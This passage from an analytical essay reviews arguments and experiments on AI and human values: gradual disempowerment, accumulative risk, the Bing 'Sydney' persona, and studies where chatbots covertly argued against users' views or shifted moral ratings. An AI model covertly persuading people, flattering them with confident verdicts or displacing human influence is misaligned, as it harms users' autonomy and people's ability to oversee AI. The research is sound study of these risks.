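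A determinist might reply that technology develops differently in industrial societies. Heilbroner took this view in a later essay, arguing that capitalism acts as a "force field" that made the path of technology more predictable in nineteenth-century America than in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. Some stress coal, others printing, population or a culture of improvement, so nobody can say which earlier choices were dead ends.

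Maas is right that societies have had more options than the surviving ones suggest. But refuting Dafoe would require an example of a society that refused a decisive technology, met rivals who had it, and stayed independent without natural defences or a protector. Cahokia never met an industrial state, and Japan changed course soon after meeting one. Over centuries, then, the constructivists have a strong case about the form technologies take and about most things that don't decide wars or markets, but much less evidence that a society can refuse a decisive technology when its rivals are strong and close.

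### What relieves the pressure

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many states, or defences so good that communities can ignore their rivals. Suppose each condition has an even chance of arising if the ones before it do not. The chance that none arises is then 12.5 per cent. If competition always decides the future in that case, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least as high.

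Societies have some freedom to restrict technologies even without these conditions. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and Assadi thinks they could become more competitive if they relaxed the rules. They can keep these restrictions because they are rich and the disadvantage is small.

Treaties can give states more freedom to refuse a technology when each side can check what the others are doing. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships and scrapped many of them. Battleships are hard to hide and take years to build, so a government that kept to the limits had time to respond to cheating. The treaty still ended at the close of 1936, after Japan decided to withdraw. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme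 in laboratories that outsiders could not inspect.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an innovation much more easily than they can stop its spread. Few countries have the wealth, education and investment to produce major innovations, but many can copy a design once they know it works. An agreement reached before the innovation exists might therefore need only a handful of governments.

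A dominant power can relieve the pressure on its allies. States began or considered thirty or more nuclear weapons programmes. Most ended without a bomb, and several of the states that never built one, such as South Korea, relied on American protection. But these allies could avoid the race only because the United States stayed in it and kept its own weapons. A power with no rivals could end the race, although its values would then matter far more than anyone else's.

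Governments and companies also claim to be under competitive pressure when they have a choice. Dotson argues that a belief in inevitable progress can be self-fulfilling, because officials who hold it only help citizens adapt, and the technology then meets little resistance. He cites research on the word "agribusiness", which its promoters used in the mid-twentieth century to make large-scale industrial farming seem inevitable in the United States and to justify government support for it. Individual farmers did face competitors who could undersell them, but the country was in no danger of being defeated by a rival with larger farms.

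## How damage spreads between the economy, culture and the state

A society that adopts a technology under competitive pressure may still be able to repair the harm that follows. In the late 1950s, doctors in dozens of countries began giving pregnant women a new sedative, thalidomide, for morning sickness, and it caused malformed limbs or other defects in more than 10,000 children. Doctors spotted the pattern, and the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in 1961. Journalists and courts took up the families' cases, and legislators tightened the rules for testing medicines. The harm stayed within one sector because people outside medicine could still act on it. A technology poses a civilisational risk only if something would make this kind of repair fail.

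### Systemic risk and sectoral harm

Systemic risk is a familiar idea in finance, where one firm's failure can bring down others. In 2008, for example, banks in the United States and Europe held similar securities based on American mortgages, so they all lost money when house prices fell. Banks that sold these securities to raise cash pushed their price down further, which left other banks short of cash.

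Researchers study the same process in power grids, the climate and epidemics. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) divides it into four stages: a small disturbance, its spread through a network, effects that amplify it, and a sudden change in the whole system once it crosses a threshold.

Systemic risk differs from sectoral harm partly because the institutions involved share an exposure, so they tend to fail together. A hospital and a bank that use different software will rarely break down on the same day, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that failures may become correlated if essential institutions depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Systemic risk also involves feedback, in which damage to one sector harms another and makes the original damage worse. For example, a banking crisis puts people out of work, and they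 then fall behind on their mortgages, which adds to the banks' losses.

Systemic failures can also disable the institutions that correct errors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their highest ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Governments and central banks could still rescue the banks, so society as a whole had not lost the ability to correct the failure. Finally, systemic failures have no single culprit, whereas families harmed by thalidomide could sue its maker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes systemic risks from AI as threats that no single actor intended, with responsibility spread so widely that the usual ways of holding people to account no longer work.

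Values matter here because people must recognise a harm before they can repair it. Everyone agreed that thalidomide had done terrible harm. But suppose a technology gradually replaces something people have come to care less about, such as an unhurried conversation with a doctor. The hospital's records would show shorter appointments, and patients who had never known anything else would not complain. A regulator with all the powers it needed might therefore see no reason to use them.

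Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, predicts that whole societies could lose the ability to notice their values eroding. This is speculation, but the same loss already happens on a small scale when a school defines learning as the test score.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly. Point 65 of the European Commission's *Article 3* limits the term to risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models and can spread widely through the products and services that use them. The risks must also significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Regulators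 therefore look for individual dangerous models, and the definition probably wouldn't cover a thousand modest programs that together took over most of a government's work, even if citizens lost all influence over the government.

### A model with three sectors

Suppose we could put a number on the damage in the economy, in culture and in the state. In each period, every sector repairs 20 per cent of its own damage and keeps the other 80 per cent. It also causes new damage in each of the other two sectors, equal to a share b of its own. Adding up the three sectors gives

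new total = (0.8 + 2b) × old total.

Damage fades if b is below 0.1 and grows if b is above it. The table starts with 100 units of damage in the economy and none elsewhere.

| Share passed to each other sector (b) | Growth factor | Total after 5 periods | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 33 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 59 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 161 | 259 | 673 |

Each sector repairs itself equally well in all three rows, and only the links between sectors differ. In the bottom row, damage in the economy falls from 100 to about 61 over the first four periods, because the economy repairs damage faster than the other sectors send it back. An economist who studied only the economy during those periods would report a steady recovery. The damage then rises again and passes 100 in the twelfth period.

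Weak repair can be as dangerous as strong links between sectors. If institutions deteriorate until each sector repairs only 5 per cent of its damage, the growth factor at b = 0.05 is 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05. Damage then grows even though the sectors barely affect one another.

Nobody has measured b for a real society, and there is no common unit for lost wages and lost trust. Damage also can't grow forever, and people may respond more strongly as things get worse. The model is useful mainly because it separates how well each institution repairs itself from how much harm it passes on, which are easy to confuse.

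### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could cause this kind of failure even if every AI system did what its owner asked and nobody planned to seize power. They concentrate on the economy, culture and the state, and make six claims:

1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
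2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some of these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.
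5. The systems depend on one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If the drift goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

The argument relies heavily on the idea that people are safe because institutions need them. Firms need people as customers and workers. In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for more than a century. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, where the government lives on income such as oil revenue and rulers can more easily ignore the public. They think other governments might become less responsive in the same way if taxes on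 AI companies replaced taxes on wages.

History only partly supports this. Slave plantations depended completely on human labour, but the slaves had hardly any influence because their owners used force. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich countries court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves. No government has ever managed without most of its people's work, so these cases are only a rough guide to how a government that could do so would behave.

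Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, shares or state payments might make people richer than ever while AI systems made a growing proportion of economic decisions. In the absolute case, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The usual economic statistics could look healthy in both cases.

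Claim 6 also needs more support than the other claims provide. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people who hand decisions to AI may keep the right to overrule it, the means to replace it and institutions that can change the arrangement. Losing influence would be an existential catastrophe only if people also lost every realistic way of getting it back.

### How culture could stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues define culture broadly, as beliefs, practices, values, art and media. They treat these as variants that compete to spread, somewhat as genes do. Some, such as a good recipe or a fair way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others exploit human weaknesses or depend on coercion.

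Until now, every belief and custom has needed people to pass it on, and this has limited the harm they could do. A community with a ruinous belief tended to lose out to its neighbours, and the belief disappeared with the community. Harmful customs could still last for centuries, but usually because they also brought some benefit.

AI could weaken this limit. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still wrote the books, chose what to film and told their friends about both. AI can produce a story, recommend it, summarise it and discuss it with readers. An idea might then survive because AI systems reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits anyone. This would be a form of technological dominance, but the values that prevailed would not have to be efficiency or power.

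A small example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes answered as "Sydney", a moody, defensive and occasionally hostile character. Users posted the conversations online, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, can now produce similar behaviour after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, and companies now usually correct the problem by adjusting their public chatbots.

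Kulveit and colleagues also worry about the pace of change. Companies already test different versions of a page or video to see which holds people's attention. With AI, they could search much more widely for conspiracy theories, political slogans or forms of entertainment that people find hard to resist. People took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and social media addiction, and they may have less time to become wary of convincing fake videos or artificial romantic partners.

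People would still have good reasons to adopt these products. Many lack patient and affectionate company, which AI can imitate at any hour. As more of social life came to involve AI, people who avoided it would miss more of what their friends were doing.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools help Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, but their cultures have little influence over the states they live in. Human culture as a whole might similarly flourish while AI systems produced and selected most of what people read and watched.

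If Hanson is right that cultures now hardly ever die out, competition between communities had already stopped removing harmful beliefs before AI arrived. But AI companies still need human customers, so for now their products have to please people. Products that please people can still harm them, but the need to please gives people some influence, though only while they have money to spend. Experiments on chatbots can measure how a conversation changes someone's opinion, but not how a culture would develop if most of its authors and readers were machines.

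### Why one system may not rescue another

Most people would expect the state to regulate the economy and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same connections can also spread harm. For decades, for instance, tobacco companies used some of their profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes to smoking.

The tobacco case also gives some grounds for optimism. Doctors, courts and legislators eventually prevailed, and the share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 per cent in 1965 to about 11 per cent in the early 2020s. But the doctors could rely on nearly everyone thinking lung cancer is bad, and the companies could not easily change that. It would be harder to campaign against a harm that people disagreed about or no longer cared about.

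Even a successful attempt to repair one of these areas can cause problems in another. Suppose AI does most of the work, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People can then buy what they need, but they rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on their work or taxes. If officials regulate AI-made media to protect culture, they gain power over what citizens read and watch. Letting citizens vote directly on more laws would give them more control over the state, but whatever was changing their beliefs would also have more influence over it.

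Kulveit and colleagues add that the same incentives operate in all three systems. Companies want cheaper work, governments want an advantage over their rivals, and some individuals want a companion who is always available. If AI weakens all three at once, none may be strong enough to help the others.

### What might slow the process

Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They propose work in four areas.

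As a first step, statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could track how much popular entertainment people still create and how complicated laws have become. These measurements could also count against the theory. If AI took over a large part of the economy while voters kept as much influence as before, the claim that damage spreads from the economy to the state would look doubtful.

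Governments could also limit AI's influence directly by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems may own and taxing the revenue they generate. These measures would reduce the benefits of AI, so companies would have a reason to evade them. A country that adopted them on its own might also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard such limits mainly as stopgaps.

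To strengthen people's influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI delegates that argue for the interests of the people they represent. Finally, they propose research into how a society of people and AI systems could continue to serve human interests. They say nobody yet has a convincing picture of such a society.

Sahoo would also put firewalls between the sectors, such as limits on corporate political speech and separate governance for cultural institutions. In the three-sector model, firewalls lower b. But they could block help as well as harm, for instance by making it harder for a healthy government to support struggling newspapers. In Sahoo's simulations, more conventional safeguards delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures depend on the simulations' assumptions, so they are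 not a forecast.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh calls the slow build-up of smaller harms "accumulative" risk, and expects a shock to trigger the final collapse. She contrasts this kind of risk with "decisive" risk, in which the catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking control.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, and its figures are not predictions. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and governments that no longer trust one another can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

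| | Kasirzadeh | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Separate harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses | The replacement of people in work, culture and government |
| How it ends | A shock causes a collapse | People lose their influence, possibly without a collapse |
| Whether people would notice | Yes, at the latest when the collapse comes | Perhaps not, if they were comfortable |
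| What happens to the technology | Much of it fails | It keeps working |

Only Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which technology could dominate a society's values for a long time. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the power cuts would also disable many AI systems, and the survivors might still want much the same things people want today. Values matter in her account mainly because people who trust neither their government nor the news find it hard to act together.

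Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but Kasirzadeh argues that societies are now far more closely connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies around the world. The same connections also helped people recover. Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence within weeks, and several vaccines were in use within a year. The pandemic is therefore good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weaker evidence that societies can't repair the damage.

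Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small harms would combine. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor the harms, much as financial regulators watch for systemic risk, and she proposes computer simulations as future work. Until someone runs those simulations, there is no good estimate of whether AI's harms would accumulate faster than people could repair them.

### Whether people would fight back

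Jedlička thinks they would, and that both accounts are implausible because they leave out conflict, mobilisation and backlash. In the three-sector model, these are a form of repair. If b is 0.15, damage grows by 10 per cent each period. But if public pressure removes a further 15 per cent of the damage each period, the growth factor falls to 0.95 and the damage slowly fades.

Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming as well as to what has already happened. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, people who believe AI will take away their influence may prevent this by organising against it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

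Societies might also divide between people who defend AI because their income depends on it and people who oppose it because they have lost work or independence. Many of the opponents would be skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the workers whom earlier machines replaced. Jedlička also expects the results to vary by region, because the European Union, China and the United States have different laws, welfare systems and ways of controlling companies.

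His criticism is partly unfair to both accounts. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes temporary recoveries, and she describes a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the process. Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolutions, but argue that AI would weaken them all. A strike is powerful because the employer needs the workers. Rulers have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd, but less so if machines did the soldiers' work. If AI reduced the effect of public pressure in the model from 15 per cent to 5 per cent, the growth factor would rise to 1.05 and the damage would grow again.

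The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Jedlička is right that the process could provoke new resistance while workers and voters still had power, and neither account examines this possibility closely. Protests and strikes over AI show that some people will organise early, but not that they will win. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that past societies' success in correcting themselves does not guarantee that future ones will. The camp that depended on AI could also speed up the process he expects people to resist.

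Resistance also depends on what people value. Jedlička cites reactance theory, the idea that people try to restore a freedom they value when they feel that someone is threatening it. Someone who loses a job will notice at once, but someone who has gradually become used to letting AI choose the news may not feel that anything is missing. Backlash therefore seems more likely against economic harm than against slow cultural change, which is the part of Kulveit and colleagues' account that matters most for values.

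### Whether slow institutions give people time

How long people keep their power to resist depends partly on how quickly AI replaces them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials will still take years under present rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and similarly argued that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, its use lags decades behind invention.

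They regard institutions as a source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. They also call for more attention to resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence against AI risks. In the three-sector model, greater resilience means that each sector repairs more of its damage. This could help against both a sudden shock and a gradual loss of influence.

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that their argument doesn't depend on speed. If every company and ministry gains something by removing a slow human step, people could still lose their influence, but over fifty years instead of ten. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that fifty years is a long time to reform institutions. They also report that AI does much better on tasks whose results are easy to check than on open-ended ones, which suggests that some human work will be hard to replace.

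Reform is difficult because the steps that delay AI's benefits are often the ones where a person can still say no. Kapoor and colleagues want to find ways to test new drugs faster, which could save many lives. But if drug reviewers were judged only on speed, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration would have looked like a bottleneck in the early 1960s, when she kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking the company for more evidence.

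## What experiments show about AI systems and human values

Researchers can assign people to chatbots at random, so their experiments identify causes much better than comparisons between whole societies do. But most of these experiments last less than an hour, and a society's values may take decades to change.

The results also differ in what they are evidence of:

- **A changed answer.** Someone replies differently to a question about a particular policy or case.
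- **A changed value.** Someone ranks their aims differently, and the new ranking affects many decisions.
- **A population becoming more alike.** The differences between people shrink, either in what they produce or in what they care about.
- **A lasting cultural shift.** A new ranking of aims spreads and survives, even among people who never used the technology.

Experiments have clearly shown that chatbots change the answers people give. They have also shown that a conversation with a chatbot can shift the values people report, but only for a few minutes. AI assistance makes people's writing more alike, but there is hardly any evidence that it makes their values more alike. No experiment has yet shown a lasting cultural shift.

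### Changing someone's answer

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human persuaders, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. Coached experts could tie with an AI that had to write at human speed and length, so the AI systems' advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

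People can change their answer to a question without changing their values. A voter who learns that a tax raises less money than she thought may turn against it while still wanting the same things from taxes. Earlier experiments on elections suggest that much of chatbots' persuasion works this way. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, though the facts did not have to be true to persuade people. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and about a third in the United States.

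In all these experiments, people took part in an arranged conversation with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use, giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively.

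Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't make people sit through an argument. This seems right for a single political issue that users seldom raise, but it is less reassuring for subjects that people discuss with chatbots every day, such as their relationships. The covert chatbot also argued against whatever each user already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A company that pushed all its users the same way could move average opinion more, even if its effect on each person were just as small.

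Advice seems to have less effect than deliberate persuasion. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people said how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money.

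Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. He points out that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, so we should expect to see the effects. He finds no evidence of them. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already transformed public opinion, but an effect of one or two points would be hard to detect among everything else that affects an election.

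### A moral judgement two weeks later

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer-lasting effect. In the study, 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong read about eight questionable acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating without telling the participant. In the other four, it chatted about harmless topics, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts once more.

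The chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for a stricter view if it was below 5. The table shows the average ratings.

| Acts | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless conversation | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

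The persuasion appeared to last and even grow, but this may be at least partly due to regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way without any persuasion, because people's judgements vary from day to day. Someone who rates an act 8 may be in an unusually harsh mood, and will probably give a rating closer to her usual one next time.

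The results for the harmless conversations in the table do not rule this out, because their average combines acts that people had judged harshly with acts they had judged mildly. If the high ratings fell and the low ones rose, the changes would largely cancel out.

Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the control ratings into those that started above 5 and those that started below. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, but the ratings the chatbot targeted did. The immediate effect is therefore probably real, although the result for leniency is only just statistically significant.

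The check is less convincing for the two-week effect. By then the control ratings that started above 5 had also fallen significantly, while the ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The gap between them had therefore narrowed, so at least part of the chatbot's effect had disappeared, although Teng and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the persuasion lasted. Their check covers the change from the first rating to the second, and from the second to the third. A better test would compare the change from the first rating to the last in both groups.

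Regression to the mean could explain some or all of the change. The average first rating was about 6. If two ratings of the same act, two weeks apart, have a correlation of 0.5, ratings that averaged 7.5 would fall to 6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 6.75 without any persuasion, and ratings that averaged 3.2 would rise to 6 − 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.6. The actual averages at the follow-up were 6.8 and 4.7, roughly what regression alone would produce. If the correlation were 0.8, regression would explain only about two fifths of the change. The lasting effect of persuasion could therefore be anywhere from nothing to substantial.

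The study also has too few people for precise estimates, especially of the stricter judgements, which rest on 26 participants. Because the control conversations were about other subjects, the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's arguments from the effect of thinking about an act for five more minutes.

Even a lasting effect might not be a change of values, despite the paper's title. Participants judged the same eight acts each time, so they may have remembered an argument about one manager without changing what they think about fairness. After two weeks, the chatbot had no overall effect on how much punishment participants thought people deserved.

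### A change in priorities that fades within minutes

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured values more directly, using chatbots that had no instructions to persuade anyone. The researchers asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. In one, a man has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner likes where they live. After each dilemma, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about values.

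Before responding to the second dilemma, 150 of the participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to promote any values or recommend a decision. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written text that set out the considerations in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The questionnaire has a scale from 1 to 6. Rahman and colleagues took the average score for personal aims, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social aims, such as security and concern for others. The chatbot users moved towards personal aims by 0.31 to 0.43 points compared with the group that read the fixed text. This is an effect size (d) of 0.37 to 0.51, or about a third to a half of the usual spread between people. By the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were close to zero.

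Nearly all of the change came from higher scores for self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Participants' raw scores for concern for others hardly fell. All three chatbots shifted participants' values in almost the same direction, and how much participants liked a chatbot did not predict the size of the shift.

Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots pass on the outlook of the rich Western countries that dominate their training. This is plausible, since earlier tests have found such an outlook in chatbots' answers. But the chatbot users also spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group, so longer reflection might explain some of the change. A control group that spent the same time writing down its own thoughts would help separate the two explanations.

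A change that fades within minutes can still matter if someone makes a decision in those minutes. A person who asks a chatbot about a job offer might accept it straight away and move to another city. The experiment lasted about half an hour, so it can't show whether hundreds of such conversations would add up to a permanent change, or whether people would get used to them.

### How often people hand over moral judgements

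People may also ask a chatbot to decide for them what is right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Another Claude model rated each relevant conversation for several kinds of risk, including the risk that users would replace their own value judgements with the AI's. It rated this risk as severe when a user systematically left moral judgements to the AI, for example by saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance.

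Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have between 10,000 and 100,000 severe cases daily. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

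Users in the worrying conversations typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot gave a confident verdict, and users rarely argued with it. They also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Companies use such ratings to train their models, so they could end up rewarding the models for giving these verdicts.

People have always asked priests, parents and friends whether they behaved badly, so asking a chatbot for a verdict does not mean that someone's values have changed. Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly adopted a value judgement that went against their own values. But their method could find such a case only if the user said so in the same conversation, and someone whose values had changed would have no reason to complain. They did find that a few people, including one who said "it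 wasn't me", regretted sending messages that the chatbot had written for them.

The figures have other weaknesses. They count conversations rather than people, so they can't show what share of users regularly leave moral judgements to a chatbot. Claude rated the conversations, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Its ratings were within one level of human ones more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

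### Writing that becomes more alike

Even if nobody's values change, people who use the same few AI systems may start to sound the same. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pooled five sets of ideas and found that in every set, the language models' ideas were more alike than people's, though the difference ranged from small to very large. This finding covers only what the models produce, and people who use them can still choose, edit or ignore the suggestions.

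Experiments with AI-assisted writers show a similar pattern. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Doshi and Hauser let some writers see story ideas from AI. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more. Each writer gains from using AI, while readers as a group get less variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. They played better, but their opening moves became more alike. Some of this convergence comes from players learning which moves are good, which is not a loss of values.

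Much of the change in writing concerns style. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI made the language more uniform and simpler but left the main content the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that an author's native language has become harder to identify from a research abstract since language models arrived. It became harder still when the researchers had a model rewrite every abstract. They treat that result as an upper limit on AI's current effect, because not all authors use AI and few let it rewrite everything.

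Using AI may also change the opinions people express in writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) describes an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay, some of them with access to AI. Essays written mostly by AI were much more likely to be neutral than to take a side. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how much to use it, so those who let the AI write most of the essay may have cared less about the question to begin with.

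The heavy users also said that the essays no longer sounded like them, so they could evidently still tell their own voice from the AI's. This is a change in what people publish rather than in what they believe, but it could still affect other people's values. If readers see only neutral essays, they may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone feels strongly, much as many supporters of car-free travel wrongly think their neighbours put the car first.

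Rahman and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that test whether users' values, as well as their writing, become more alike. The chatbots moved participants' values in the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that participants were converging on the same ranking of values, just as people who all take one step north end up no closer together. By the third dilemma, however, chatbot users differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others. Their advice did not become more alike. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversations, and those conversations differed.

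### Beliefs that circulate between people and AI

A society could become more uniform if AI learned from people, people learned from AI, and the cycle repeated. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this loop mathematically. In the model, many people try to estimate an unknown number, and each regularly receives a little evidence of their own. They also consult the same AI, which forms its opinion from theirs. People do not realise that the AI's opinion already includes their own, so they treat it as independent confirmation and count the same evidence twice.

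The outcome depends on

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI.

A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and a trust of 0.1 means counting it for a tenth as much. Multiplying the three numbers gives how much confidence comes back each time a belief travels from the AI to the people and back. If the result is below 1, the returning confidence shrinks each time, new evidence gradually outweighs it, and everyone approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the returning confidence grows exponentially while the evidence accumulates only steadily, so the group becomes more and more certain of a false answer that depends on its early guesses.

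With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. With hundreds of millions of users, far less trust would be enough, but an AI with more users would normally give each of them less weight. If it gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the number of people, the number of people cancels out, and the threshold is crossed only if people trust the AI more than they trust their own judgement.

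The model also leaves out other sources of information. An AI can learn from experiments and mathematical proofs as well as from its users, and users can talk to one another and check facts. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these influences could prevent lock-in, and that nobody knows how strong they are. The model is also hard to apply to values, because it assumes there is a true number to find. It can suggest how people might become overconfident about a shared value, but it can't show whether the value is mistaken.

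Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held an opinion on a controversial subject and regularly consulted an "authority" that summarised all the copies' views. On all four subjects, the copies ended up close to one extreme. However, the copies were following instructions about how far to trust the authority, and people might be more stubborn.

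For evidence about real people, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT models, held over a year through a website other than ChatGPT's own. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned, identified those related to morality, politics or religion, and arranged all the concepts in a tree with similar ones close together. They counted diversity as high if two concepts picked at random were usually far apart on the tree.

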